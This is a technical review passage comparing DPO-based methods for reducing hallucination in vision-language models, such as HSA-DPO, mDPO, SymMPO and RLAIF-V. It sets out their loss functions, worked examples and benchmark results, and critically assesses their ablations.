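*Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, which introduced HSA-DPO (hallucination severity-aware DPO), uses OpenAI's models only to label a small starting set of 5,000 descriptions of Visual Genome images and 1,000 answers to reasoning questions. GPT-4 labelled the descriptions using the annotated objects and their coordinates as text, and GPT-4V labelled the answers using the image.

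They labelled each sentence as clean or as containing an object, attribute or relationship error, and explained why. They also rated each error's severity:

- 1 point for a minor detail that hardly affects the picture as a whole
- 2 points for a noticeable error that leaves the scene understandable
- 3 points for an error or invention that fundamentally changes how a reader would understand the scene

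The team then fine-tuned InternVL-Chat-Plus, an open vision-language model, to produce the same labels, explanations and scores. On MHaluBench, an existing test of hallucination detectors, it reached an F1 score of 85.5% on single claims, compared with 81.6% for a system that combines GPT-4V with other visual tools. On the team's own human-labelled test, it correctly classified 87.3% of segments as hallucinated or not, compared with 63.3% for GPT-4V. GPT-4V scored lower because it flagged nearly everything. It caught 98.7% of the errors, but 40% of its flags were false alarms.

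The detector probably outperformed GPT-4, whose labels it learned from, because GPT-4 had human annotations to work from when it labelled the descriptions. The detector was less reliable at finer distinctions, with an accuracy of 74.3%. The paper's main results don't include an accuracy figure for the severity scores.

Each preference pair starts with a new answer, which the detector checks sentence by sentence. LLaVA-1.5-13B then uses the list of detected errors to rewrite the answer. The rewritten answer becomes the preferred one and the original the rejected one. The team estimates that 16,000 pairs cost $600, compared with $1,600 for labels from GPT-4V and $4,800 for human labels. The human figure is probably too low for written corrections, because it works out to 30 cents per pair, which was the price of a simple comparison for LLaVA-RLHF.

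### Where severity enters the loss

*Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* averages the severity scores over all T sentences of the rejected answer, counting clean sentences as zero:

S = (sum of the severity scores) / T

The average then multiplies the rejected answer's implicit reward:

loss = −log σ( r̂(m, x, y⁺) − S · r̂(m, x, y⁻) )

Suppose a five-sentence description of the dog on the rug gets the colour of its collar wrong (1 point) and adds a cat (3 points). Then S = (1 + 3)/5 = 0.8. With only the collar error, S would be 0.2. At the start of training, the push against the rejected answer is proportional to S, so it is four times as strong for the description with both errors as for the one with only the collar error.

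Plain DPO corresponds to S = 1, however, so even the description with both errors starts with a weaker push than plain DPO would give it. An S below 1 is probably typical. If 37% of sentences contain an error, as in LLaVA-1.5's descriptions before HA-DPO, and the average error scores 2 points, S is about 0.7. The method mostly reduces the penalty on mild cases rather than increasing it on severe ones.

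The factor also affects whether good answers become less likely. In the earlier example of likelihood displacement, plain DPO gave the same loss whether both answers became less likely or the preferred one rose. The table applies HSA-DPO's loss to the same probabilities, first for the five-sentence description and then for a two-sentence answer with the same two errors, for which S = 2:

| Loss | Both fall | Preferred answer rises |
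|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| HSA-DPO, S = 0.8 | 0.201 | 0.168 |
| HSA-DPO, S = 2 | 0.011 | 0.030 |

The loss favours raising the preferred answer's probability when S is below 1, but favours lowering the probabilities of both answers when S is above 1. Short answers full of errors could therefore make displacement worse, although they are probably rare among detailed descriptions.

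As with FDPO, the loss no longer follows from the RLHF objective. The two β log Z terms cancel only if both rewards have the same weight, and here (1 − S) · β log Z is left over. HSA-DPO also reduces the sentence labels to one number for the whole answer, so the loss reflects that this answer was worse than others, but not that the cat was a worse error than the collar.

### What the weighting added

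The team trained LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat with plain DPO and with HSA-DPO, using the same pairs for both methods. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Object HalBench, response level | AMBER hallucination rate | AMBER coverage | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 46.3 | 36.4 | 51.0 | – |
| with plain DPO | 6.7 | 15.5 | 47.8 | 50 |
| with HSA-DPO | 5.3 | 13.4 | 47.3 | 48 |
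| Qwen-VL-Chat | 36.0 | 31.0 | 53.2 | 43 |
| with plain DPO | 14.3 | 19.7 | 53.2 | 38 |
| with HSA-DPO | 11.0 | 19.0 | 52.4 | 34 |

Plain DPO on the AI-written pairs accounts for nearly all of the improvement. For LLaVA-1.5, severity weighting removed the errors from another four of 300 descriptions on Object HalBench and 21 of 1,004 on AMBER. Any one of these differences could be chance. They all point the same way, which is some evidence of a small benefit, but coverage also fell slightly for both models. (The paper's abstract gives reductions of 76.3% on Object HalBench and 36.1% on AMBER. The table implies 89% and 63%.)

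There is little sign that the weighting works by removing severe errors first. If it did, average severity would probably fall by more than the hallucination rate. GPT-4V's average severity rating for LLaVA-1.5's answers fell by 8%, from 0.65 with plain DPO to 0.60 with HSA-DPO, while the hallucination rate on AMBER fell by 14%. The gain might come from penalising rejected answers less strongly. The ablation can't rule this out because it includes no run with a constant factor, such as 0.7.

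The detector mattered far more. When LLaVA rewrote the answers without a list of detected errors, the response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 42.1%, barely better than without preference training.

### Is the detector a reward model?

The detector is a separate network, trained on labelled answers, that takes an image and an answer and returns scores. FGAIF's reward models do much the same for PPO. In that sense, HSA-DPO brings back the reward model that DPO was meant to remove, so calling the whole method "reward-free" would be misleading.

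HSA-DPO runs the detector only once, before training starts, and stores the results. The policy therefore cannot learn to exploit the detector's mistakes through trial and error, as it did with the reward model in LLaVA-RLHF. But the detector is not applied to errors that the policy starts to make later. Errors that it consistently misses also remain in the "corrected" answers, so DPO may teach the model to prefer them.

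The detector's explanations also help the rewriter produce a better answer, whereas a reward model only scores the answers it is given. HSA-DPO's success therefore suggests that a learned judge of faithfulness can be useful without PPO, but it is only weak evidence that DPO doesn't need such a judge.

### Errors the model does not notice

Xu, Zhu and colleagues, in *Adaptive Hallucination Alleviation in Multimodal Large Language Models*, keep the severity factor in the same place in the loss but define severity differently. Their method, HD-DPO, asks the model being trained whether one of its own sentences contains a hallucination. The sentence gets 0.5 points if the model recognises the error unaided, 1 point if it does so only after reading GPT-4V's explanation, and 1.5 points if it still doesn't recognise the error after reading the explanation.

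A second score starts at 1, rises by 0.5 for each additional type of error and is 20% higher if an object is wrong. The sentence's severity is the product of the two scores. An invented cat that the model never detects scores 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8, while a wrong colour that it detects at once scores 0.5. HD-DPO averages only over the sentences with errors, weighted by length, so sentences without errors do not lower the factor below 1.

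On the same 5,000 pairs, severity weighting reduced LLaVA-1.5's CHAIRs from 5.6% with plain DPO to 4.5%. It also reduced the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 49% to 44%, a difference of about five answers. The gain on MMHal-Bench is larger than HSA-DPO's with LLaVA-1.5. The drop in CHAIRs is small compared with the drop from 47.3% to 5.6% that came from DPO and the choice of training images.

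### EMPO: extra weight for entities

Severity scores weight whole answers, whereas EMPO (entity-centric multimodal preference optimisation) gives more weight to the tokens that name key entities (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2025, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization*). It multiplies each entity token's log-probability by 0.7 and every other token's by 0.3. In "a brown dog lies on a rug", "dog" and "rug" would count about 2.3 times as much as "lies". Dense DPO gave human-corrected tokens 5 times the weight of other tokens, but EMPO doesn't need people to mark tokens because GPT-4o-mini identifies the entities.

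EMPO also adds two further comparisons to the usual one between answers. In one, an image-editing model deletes or replaces some of the entities in the picture, and the model learns to find the original answer more likely with the original image. The other does the same with an altered instruction. Training LLaVA-1.5-7B on RLAIF-V's data gave these results:

| Version | Object HalBench, response level | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate |
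|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 19.1% | 36.6% |
| EMPO | 7.2% | 25.6% |
| Without entity weights | 7.5% | 28.1% |
| Without altered instructions | 8.5% | 30.9% |
| Without altered images | 10.8% | 34.4% |

Removing the entity weights added less than one hallucinated description in 300 on Object HalBench and about two hallucinated answers in 96 on MMHal-Bench. Nearly all of the gain over plain DPO came from the additional comparisons.

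### TARS: altering the prompt

TARS, a "token-adaptive preference strategy", changes the prompt rather than the weights of the answer tokens. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025) argue in *TARS* that when DPO repeatedly uses the same fixed text, the model learns accidental links between wording and preferred answers. They use CLIP to measure how closely each prompt token matches the image, then mask or replace the tokens that match least. In "Describe the dog in this picture", "the" might change while "dog" stays. TARS changes fewer tokens when CLIP's ranking of them is clearer.

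The DPO loss then uses the altered prompt with the original pair of answers. A second loss term compares the model's internal states with those of the reference model after a Fourier transform, which separates broad patterns across the text from local changes. This is meant to keep the overall meaning stable without requiring every token's state to match.

The paper presents this as a min-max problem, in which training minimises the loss under the most damaging change to the prompt. In practice, TARS uses CLIP's ranking to approximate that change rather than searching for it.

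The following results are for LLaVA-1.5-7B, trained on 4,800 of RLHF-V's pairs:

| Version | AMBER hallucination rate | AMBER coverage | Object HalBench, response level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 26.4% | 56.6% | 14.0% |
| Altered prompts, without CLIP's ranking | 18.5% | 55.1% | 12.6% |
| Altered prompts, with CLIP's ranking | 15.1% | 58.3% | 12.5% |
| Full TARS | 13.2% | 59.6% | 12.0% |

More than half of the improvement on AMBER came from altering prompt tokens without regard to the image. Choosing the tokens with CLIP helped further and also raised coverage, so the model was not merely saying less. On Object HalBench, the full method improved on plain DPO by only six descriptions in 300.

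Altering prompts adds variety to a small dataset, and ordinary data augmentation achieved much of the same effect. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write more preferred answers, bringing the total to 28,800 samples, and plain DPO then reached a hallucination rate of 16.0% on AMBER. TARS still did better with a sixth of the data, and combining it with the augmentation reduced the rate to 12.3%.

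### Uncertainty-aware exploratory DPO

Several methods give more weight to answer tokens whose scores change when the image becomes noisy, including the one by Gu and colleagues that did better than dense DPO. Zhang, Mao and colleagues argue in *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) that this reinforces what the model already sees. If the model recognises the men in a picture but overlooks the ships behind them, noise will change the score for "men" much more than the score for "ships", so training will give more weight to "men".

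Their method, UE-DPO, calculates two quantities for every answer token. Sensitivity is the drop in the token's score when the image becomes noisy. For uncertainty, the method finds the word that the model would choose with the noisy image, and then compares the two words' scores with the clear image:

u = score of the word chosen from the noisy image − score of the actual word

Suppose the preferred answer mentions a clock on the wall, but the model would predict "picture" from the noisy image. If "picture" scores 9 and "clock" scores 6 with the clear image, then u = 3, which means the model still favours "picture".

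In the preferred answer, UE-DPO selects the 40% of tokens with the lowest sensitivity and gives them the weight

1 + α · σ( (u − μ) / s )

where μ is a low reference value for u among these tokens, s is their standard deviation and α is 0.3 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. If the clock's u is one standard deviation above μ, its weight is 1.22. In the rejected answer, UE-DPO takes the 40% of tokens with the highest sensitivity and subtracts the same term from 1, so that training does not punish details the model has seen correctly. All other tokens keep a weight of 1.

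The team tested the two halves of the method separately on LLaVA-1.5-7B, with two datasets. The figures are hallucination rates:

| Weighted answers | RLHF-V data: AMBER | RLHF-V data: MMHal-Bench | RLAIF-V data: AMBER | RLAIF-V data: MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain DPO) | 22.9% | 60% | 13.4% | 38% |
| Rejected only | 21.7% | 55% | 14.1% | 40% |
| Preferred only | 17.1% | 50% | 12.8% | 37% |
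| Both | 17.4% | 48% | 12.5% | 37% |

Nearly all of the benefit of the weights comes from the preferred answers. The benefit also depends heavily on the dataset. The weights reduced the hallucination rate on AMBER by 5.5 points with RLHF-V's human corrections, but by only 0.9 points with RLAIF-V's larger set of AI-labelled pairs. Plain DPO on the RLAIF-V data did better than the full method on the RLHF-V data.

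The weights helped more with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a newer model. After training on RLHF-V's data, its hallucination rate on AMBER was 22.6% with plain DPO and 14.7% with UE-DPO. On MMHal-Bench, plain DPO raised the rate from 49% to 52%, while UE-DPO lowered it to 41%.

These results show that the weights can help, but not whether weighting sensitive tokens is a mistake. On the same RLHF-V data, Gu and colleagues' method gave LLaVA-1.5-7B a rate of 51% on MMHal-Bench, three answers more than UE-DPO's 48%. With the 13B model, the difference was one answer. For both model sizes, Gu and colleagues' method had slightly higher accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions, while UE-DPO had slightly higher F1 scores.

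UE-DPO's measure of uncertainty also comes from the model, and it does not distinguish details the model has neglected from details the model cannot see. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the preferred answer mentions other people, who appear as tiny figures in the background. UE-DPO gives these words extra weight. If the image encoder cannot make the figures out, the model can learn to mention them only by guessing. Sun and colleagues think this is how fine-tuning first teaches models to hallucinate.

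## mDPO: comparing images as well as answers

Giving some words more weight than others helps faithfulness only if DPO learns about the image from its preference pairs. In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) removed the images to test whether it does.

### Training without images

The mDPO paper compares two DPO runs on Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small vision-language model. Both used 10,000 preference pairs from Silkie, a dataset with answers from 12 models. One run was ordinary DPO, and the other had every image removed from the training data, so Bunny had to learn which answer was better from the text alone. Both versions received images during testing. Ordinary DPO raised Bunny's MMHal-Bench score from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6, and DPO without images did about as well or slightly better.

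The images had apparently added nothing, but ordinary DPO gained only 0.17 points on a test of 96 questions, so there was hardly any improvement to which they could have contributed. Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies*, later measured the effect more directly by comparing the log-probabilities that a model gives to accurate and to hallucinated answers. DPO widened the gap between them by 0.44 when the model had the image and by 0.53 when it did not, so the preference it taught was at least as strong without the image.

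The loss allows this because it depends only on the margin between the two implicit rewards. One can split an answer's implicit reward into its average over all images, a(x, y), and a remainder that depends on the particular image, b(m, x, y). The margin is then

margin = [ a(x, y⁺) − a(x, y⁻) ] + [ b(m, x, y⁺) − b(m, x, y⁻) ]

Suppose the rejected answers in a dataset often end with a remark about the mood of the scene. Training can make such remarks less likely for every image, which increases the first bracket and leaves the second at zero. If this produces a margin of 2, only about a quarter of the original push remains for learning from the picture. The reward models that barely used the image probably relied on cues of this kind.

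The implicit reward measures only how the policy has changed from the reference model, so a policy trained on text cues can still use the image about as well as the reference model did. Wang and colleagues' results give little support for their suggestion that DPO may increase the tendency to ignore the image. On questions with a false premise, like the one about the rider of a riderless motorcycle, ordinary DPO raised Bunny's score from 0.83 to 1.50.

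### The three terms of mDPO

Let m′ be an altered copy of the image m. mDPO's loss is the sum of three terms:

answer pair: −log σ( r̂(m, x, y⁺) − r̂(m, x, y⁻) )

image pair: −log σ( r̂(m, x, y⁺) − r̂(m′, x, y⁺) )

anchor: −log σ( r̂(m, x, y⁺) − δ )

The answer pair uses ordinary DPO. The image pair has the same answer on both sides, so a(x, y⁺) cancels. A model that ignores the image therefore stays at a margin of zero and a loss of 0.693. Wang and colleagues use a random crop of the original image as m′. They give its range as 0–20% of the image but don't make clear whether this is the share kept or removed. If the crop shows only a corner of the rug, training raises the implicit reward of "a brown dog lies on a rug" for the full photograph relative to the crop.

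The anchor counteracts DPO's tendency to make preferred answers less likely. In the earlier example, DPO's loss was the same whether the preferred answer's log-probability fell or rose by 5. With the threshold δ at zero, mDPO's default, the anchor adds 0.974 to the loss in the first case and 0.474 in the second. It penalises low rewards without ruling them out, and it keeps pushing the reward up after it passes δ, but more and more weakly. FDPO's loss for accurate segments has the same form.

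Wang and colleagues trained Bunny and LLaVA-1.5-7B with both methods on the same 10,000 pairs:

| Model | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | Object HalBench, response level | AMBER hallucination rate | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny 3B | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% | 64.9% | 75.6% |
| with DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% | 58.9% | 74.1% |
| with mDPO | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% | 37.7% | 67.4% |
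| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2.19 | 57% | 54.7% | 34.7% | 51.8% |
| with DPO | 2.14 | 65% | 49.0% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| with mDPO | 2.39 | 54% | 35.7% | 24.5% | 52.4% |

mDPO clearly reduced hallucination in both models. Bunny also mentioned fewer of the objects in the picture, which accounts for some of its improvement, but LLaVA's coverage stayed slightly above where it started. When experts compared Bunny's answers on MMHal-Bench, they preferred plain DPO's in only 11% of cases.

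With Bunny, about half of mDPO's gain over DPO on MMHal-Bench came from the 12 questions with a false premise, where the score rose from 1.50 to 4.17. A model has to check a false premise against the picture to reject it, so this is some evidence that mDPO made Bunny use the image more. But the sample is small, and a model that had only become more willing to contradict the user would also score well.

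Removing terms from the loss shows how much each contributed for Bunny:

| Terms in the loss | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | Object HalBench, response level |
|---|---|---|
| Answer pair (plain DPO) | 56% | 44.3% |
| Answer pair and anchor | 53% | 40.3% |
| Answer pair and image pair | 48% | 34.3% |
| All three | 42% | 27.0% |

The image pair helped more than the anchor, and using both helped slightly more than the sum of their separate effects. This is probably because the image pair, like plain DPO, can make the correct answer less likely, and the anchor discourages that.

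The choice of m′ also affected the hallucination rate on Object HalBench. With an unrelated photograph, the rate was 40.7%, no better than with no image pair. A crop in the 20–50% range gave 33.7%, and a standard set of random distortions gave 32.3%. Wang and colleagues conclude that an unrelated image is too easy to tell apart from the original, while a mildly distorted one may still support the answer as well as the original did.

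### What happens to Z

The β log Z terms cancel only within one image, so mDPO's image pair leaves a constant c behind:

r(m, x, y⁺) − r(m′, x, y⁺) = r̂(m, x, y⁺) − r̂(m′, x, y⁺) + c

c = β log [ Z(m, x) / Z(m′, x) ]

mDPO leaves out c, and so do CHiP and OPA-DPO, which also use image pairs. Liu and colleagues object that the loss therefore no longer follows from the RLHF objective. If u is the margin without c, the weight on the pair should be σ(−(u + c)), but mDPO uses σ(−u).

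In the two-answer example from FDPO, if the reference model answers accurately 90% of the time for the original image and 10% of the time for the crop, the two values of Z make c about 1.0. According to the derivation, the weight on this pair should then be 0.26 at the start of training, but mDPO uses 0.5, about twice as much.

The objection is less damaging than it sounds, because one can subtract β log Z(m, x) from every reward for an image without changing either the preferences between its answers or the optimal policy. After this subtraction, Z is 1 for every image and c is zero. However, mDPO has no justification for assuming that comparisons between images follow the Bradley-Terry model on exactly this reward scale. No annotator made those comparisons; the researchers treated the full image as preferred because they had cropped the other one.

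### SymMPO: two images with an answer each

Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the second image its own answer. Their method, symmetric multimodal preference optimisation (SymMPO), uses CLIP to find the most similar other photograph in the dataset. If y is a correct answer for image m, and y′ is a correct answer to the same prompt for image m′, the central loss is

−log σ( r̂(m, x, y) − r̂(m, x, y′) ) − log σ( r̂(m′, x, y′) − r̂(m′, x, y) )

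Each comparison now stays within one image, so Z cancels in both. The full method also includes an ordinary DPO term, anchors for both answers and a small penalty if the two margins differ.

The policy also cannot reduce this loss by learning only a text cue, an advantage that may matter more than the one concerning Z. Suppose the policy prefers y to y′ by the same margin d whatever the image. The two margins are then d and −d, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−d)) + log(1 + e^d). This is lowest at d = 0, where it equals 1.386, its value at the start of training. Recognising a damaged image does not help either, because both photographs are intact.

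Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 with all three methods on data from the same 21,400 images and prompts:

| Model and method | Object HalBench, response level | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | Accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, DPO | 12.9% | 49.0% | 71.3% |
| 7B, mDPO | 19.9% | 50.0% | 80.6% |
| 7B, SymMPO | 19.5% | 42.7% | 82.6% |
| 13B, DPO | 15.4% | 45.8% | 69.2% |
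| 13B, mDPO | 20.9% | 43.8% | 83.8% |
| 13B, SymMPO | 20.4% | 39.6% | 84.9% |

Both methods that compare images did much better than DPO on yes/no questions but worse on long descriptions. Liu and colleagues suspect that the AI-written captions used to build the answers missed fine details. This does not explain why plain DPO did better on long descriptions, because it learned from answers based on the same captions. Without figures for coverage or length, it is unclear whether DPO's descriptions were more accurate or just shorter.

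SymMPO beat mDPO by seven answers out of 96 on MMHal-Bench for the 7B model and by four for the 13B model. On Object HalBench, the difference was only one or two descriptions in 300. Removing the symmetric loss raised the 7B model's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 42.7% to 50.0%, but lowered it on Object HalBench from 19.5% to 18.1%. Removing the anchors raised the MMHal-Bench rate more, to 59.4%. None of these runs isolates the effect of Z, because SymMPO also changes the second image and adds an answer for it.

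JoMPO, a similar method by Kim and Yoon (2026), does better on descriptions even though it brings back the Z problem. In *Joint Multimodal Preference Optimization for Fine-Grained Visual-Textual Alignment*, they argue that cropped or noisy images teach a model to avoid visible damage rather than to look at the content. They collected pairs of images that CLIP represents almost identically but DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text, represents differently. In one pair, a monarch butterfly faces left in one picture and right in the other. JoMPO compares the two answers under each image, as SymMPO does. It also ranks each answer's implicit reward across conditions, so that it should be highest with the matching image, lower with no image and lowest with the wrong one.

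On 5,000 of these pairs, plain DPO gave LLaVA-1.5-7B a response-level rate of 28.3% on Object HalBench. Adding image pairs with cropped images reduced it only to 26.0%, while JoMPO reached 12.3%. Coverage on AMBER was almost the same for DPO (59.0%) and JoMPO (58.9%), so JoMPO did not improve by mentioning fewer objects. JoMPO's ranking compares rewards across images, where Z does not cancel, so its success suggests that well-chosen images matter more than strict agreement with the RLHF objective. But JoMPO also learns from both images in each pair, so it gets more out of the same data than plain DPO does.

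### Re-Align and HII-DPO: retrieved and masked images

Re-Align, a method from 2025, also retrieves similar images, but uses them as the rejected side of an image pair. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *HII-DPO* that both these images and randomly cropped ones often lack the context that makes a model hallucinate, and that much of the preferred answer may still be true of them. If only the chair is missing from m′, "a brown dog lies on a rug beside a chair" is still mostly correct, but the image pair lowers the implicit reward of the whole sentence.

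HII-DPO first finds images on which the model relies on its expectations. An object detector locates an object, such as the sink in a bathroom, and a program masks it until the detector can no longer find it. The model then describes the masked image ten times. If at least five of the descriptions mention the sink, the image counts as hallucination-inducing and goes into the training set. The model also generates both answers in each preference pair. They share an opening, but the next sentence is accurate in one and names an absent object in the other. Because both answers describe the same masked image, this is ordinary DPO, and Z cancels.

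The key ablation replaces these images with pictures that have a random object masked. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, the response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 52.7% without training to 9.3% with random masks and 4.0% with the selected images. Most of the gain therefore came from using accurate sentence pairs on masked pictures, regardless of which object was masked.

Yang and colleagues also built a test from about 800 masked pictures on which several models hallucinated the missing object. It asks whether the object is visible and, separately, requests a description. The table shows how often LLaVA-1.5 wrongly reported the object:

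| Training | 7B, question | 7B, description | 13B, question | 13B, description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2% | 68.6% | 69.5% | 67.9% |
| Re-Align | 49.9% | 49.0% | 39.4% | 51.1% |
| mDPO | 50.7% | 53.2% | 45.6% | 48.3% |
| Plain DPO | – | – | 46.2% | 35.0% |
| HII-DPO | 28.1% | 18.8% | 43.8% | 17.5% |

This comes closer than ordinary benchmarks to testing whether a model relies on the image, and the results don't favour image pairs. With the 7B model, mDPO and Re-Align hardly changed the answers to direct questions. With the 13B model, plain DPO did about as well as mDPO on questions and better on descriptions, although the two methods were trained on different data.

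HII-DPO's lead is harder to interpret. A model can do well on this test by mentioning fewer typical objects or by answering "no" more often, and the test has no matching pictures in which the object is present. HII-DPO's training images also contain the same kind of mask as the test images. Its results on ordinary photographs show that it learned more than how to recognise masks, but they don't show that it makes better use of the image.

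Yang and colleagues reduced hallucination further by adding image pairs made with their masked pictures to SENTINEL, an existing set of sentence-level preference pairs. The hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 5.5% to 1.5%, and the rate in descriptions of masked pictures fell from 38.8% to 8.6%. Accuracy on three general question-answering tests also fell, by 0.7 to 1.4 points. They attribute this loss to penalising statements that were still true of the masked picture, which may make a model more reluctant to give details. In their tests, mDPO and Re-Align also lowered the 7B model's accuracy at reading text in images by more than ten points, which is hard to reconcile with better use of the image.

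### P²-DPO: learning from better and worse views

Models sometimes attend to the right part of an image and still give the wrong answer. In *P2-DPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use this to generate preference pairs without outside feedback. They crop the region the model attends to most. The model writes the preferred answer with this close-up alongside the full image, and the rejected answer with the region partly erased. DPO then compares both answers under the original image, so Z cancels here too.

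Another set of pairs, meant to improve robustness, takes the preferred answer from the clean image and the rejected answer from a noisy one, but training scores both with the noisy image. A "calibration" term also rewards the model if the close-up makes the preferred answer more likely than the erased version does. This term directly encourages the model to rely on the image, though it doesn't follow from the RLHF objective.

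In the ablation, LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on AMBER was 36.4% before training and 29.3% after training with the full method. The rate was 34.7% without the close-up pairs, 33.6% without the noise pairs and 33.1% without the calibration term. These differences are imprecise, because the paper's main results give 26.7% for the same full method.

Zhang and colleagues also tested more directly how the model used the image. For questions about text in photographs, they divided its average attention inside the relevant area by its average attention elsewhere. This ratio rose from 14.7 to 18.7, compared with 15.6 for plain DPO on RLHF-V's human corrections. But the method is based on the observation that models can attend to the right place and still answer wrongly, so more attention there does not prove better use of it. Accuracy on questions where the ratio was already high is stronger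 evidence. It rose from 66.3% to 70.1%, compared with 65.7% for plain DPO. On POPE, the method beat the original model by more than four F1 points with moderately noisy images and by about two with clean ones. The model had trained on noisy images, so this shows that it learned to use those better, but not necessarily clear ones.

### Oriented Pickup Preference Optimization: strengthening the evidence

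Oriented Pickup Preference Optimization (OPPO), by Zou and colleagues, also starts from the model's attention. It warps the image to enlarge the attended region, instead of cutting that region out, and keeps the rest visible. For the same correct answer, the implicit reward should be higher with the warped image than with the original, and higher with the original than with a noisy copy. Both comparisons are between different images, so Z does not cancel in either.

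Zou and colleagues chose this approach because warping, even without training, raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on questions about text in images from 49.3% to 58.1%. They conclude that the model often detects the evidence but gives it too little weight. An equally good explanation is that warping gives the image encoder enough pixels to resolve the relevant region. In that case, training the model to be more confident would not make the original image easier to read.

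With LLaVA-NeXT, removing the ranking of views raised the response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 4.3% to 9.0%. Another run shifted the attention maps at random, so that the warping enlarged the wrong regions, and the rate was 7.5%. So about two thirds of the ranking's benefit depended on enlarging the right regions. This comparison is better evidence than the ablation alone that image content matters during training, although the differences amount to a small number of descriptions if the test has the usual 300.

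OPPO widened the gap in log-probability between accurate and hallucinated answers by 0.50 with the image, slightly more than DPO's 0.44. Without the image, it widened the gap by 0.51, slightly less than DPO's 0.53. Both differences from DPO are in the intended direction, but even though OPPO explicitly ranks images during training, it strengthened the model's preference for accurate answers just as much without the image as with it.

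## RLAIF-V: preferences drawn from the model's own answers

mDPO and the methods that followed it change what DPO compares. RLAIF-V, from much of the team behind RLHF-V, keeps the ordinary DPO loss and changes where the preference pairs come from. The same model writes both answers in each pair, and an open-source vision-language model judges which one is more faithful. The method needs no human corrections and no proprietary model such as GPT-4V.

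### From sampled answers to preference pairs

If a person or GPT-4 writes only the preferred answers, DPO can teach the model to recognise the writer's style instead of the errors. To avoid this, *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) samples several answers to the same image and prompt from one model, changing only the random seed, so the answers should differ mainly in content. *MiniCPM-V* (2024), a report on models designed to run on phones, describes using the method with ten answers per prompt and 6,000 pairs in all.

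A language model then splits each answer into single factual claims, leaves out opinions and turns every claim into a yes/no question. The team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 for this step. Another model, the labeller, looks at the image and answers each question separately. It rejects a claim if it gives "no" a higher probability than "yes". An answer's score is

score = −(number of rejected claims)

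Suppose the picture shows a brown dog on a rug beside an empty chair, and the model has written these two descriptions:

- A: "A brown dog lies on a rug beside an empty chair. A clock hangs on the wall."
- B: "A brown dog lies on a rug with a cat beside it. There are two chairs, and a clock hangs on the wall."

With made-up probabilities, the labeller's results might look like this:

| Question | Claim appears in | "Yes" | "No" |
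|---|---|---|---|
| Is the dog brown? | A and B | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Is the dog lying on a rug? | A and B | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| Is there an empty chair beside the dog? | A | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| Is there a cat beside the dog? | B | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| Are there two chairs? | B | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Is there a clock on the wall? | A and B | 0.30 | 0.66 |

A has one rejected claim and B has three, so their scores are −1 and −3, and A becomes the preferred answer.

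RLAIF-V keeps at most two such pairs per prompt. Scoring answers by the number of rejected claims tends to favour short answers, which make fewer claims, so it also drops pairs with a very short preferred answer until the average difference in length is less than one word. People agreed with 96.7% of the preferences based on the number of rejected claims, compared with 83.3% of those based on the share of claims rejected.

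After a round of DPO on these pairs, the trained model writes new answers, the labeller scores them, and training continues on the new pairs. The full procedure has four rounds.

### Results with a stronger labeller and with self-labelling

Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.5 with labels from the much larger LLaVA-NeXT. OmniLMM, a stronger 12B model, labelled its own answers. The figures are percentages of answers with a hallucination:

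| Model | Object HalBench | MHumanEval | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 54.5 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
| with RLAIF-V | 10.5 | 44.5 | 32.3 |
| OmniLMM 12B | 19.4 | 52.7 | 36.5 |
| with RLAIF-V | 4.5 | 35.6 | 32.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 12.6 | 53.4 | 34.4 |
| GPT-4V | 13.6 | 45.9 | 28.1 |

On Object HalBench, the object hallucination rate fell by 80.7% for LLaVA 1.5 and by 76.8% for OmniLMM. The reductions were much smaller on MHumanEval, where people look for every kind of error, at 33.7% and 32.4%. OmniLMM still had an error in 52 of its 146 answers there (35.6%), 15 fewer than GPT-4V. On MMHal-Bench, self-labelling removed the errors from only four of OmniLMM's 96 answers.

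After training, LLaVA 1.5 hallucinated less than the model that labelled its data. This is possible because checking one short claim is easier than writing a whole description, as Jing and Du also argue for FGAIF. This difference would also explain how a model can improve by training on its own labels. It may add a clock to a description because living rooms often have one, yet answer "no" when asked only whether there is a clock.

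Yu and colleagues built a benchmark, RefoMB, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answer with GPT-4V's, using a long, human-checked description of the image. After training, OmniLMM's win rate rose from 44.7% to 58.1% on trustworthiness and from 18.5% to 28.3% overall, so it did not become more faithful at the cost of being less useful on this test. The lower overall win rate does show that answers more trustworthy than GPT-4V's were not always better overall.

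### What each step contributes

An earlier version of the paper compares claim-by-claim labels with a single score for the whole answer, using three labellers. LLaVA 1.5's response-level rate on Object HalBench was 53.6% before training and changed as follows:

| Labeller | Score for whole answer | Claim by claim |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B (labelling itself) | 48.4% | 39.5% |
| OmniLMM 12B | 46.7% | 33.0% |
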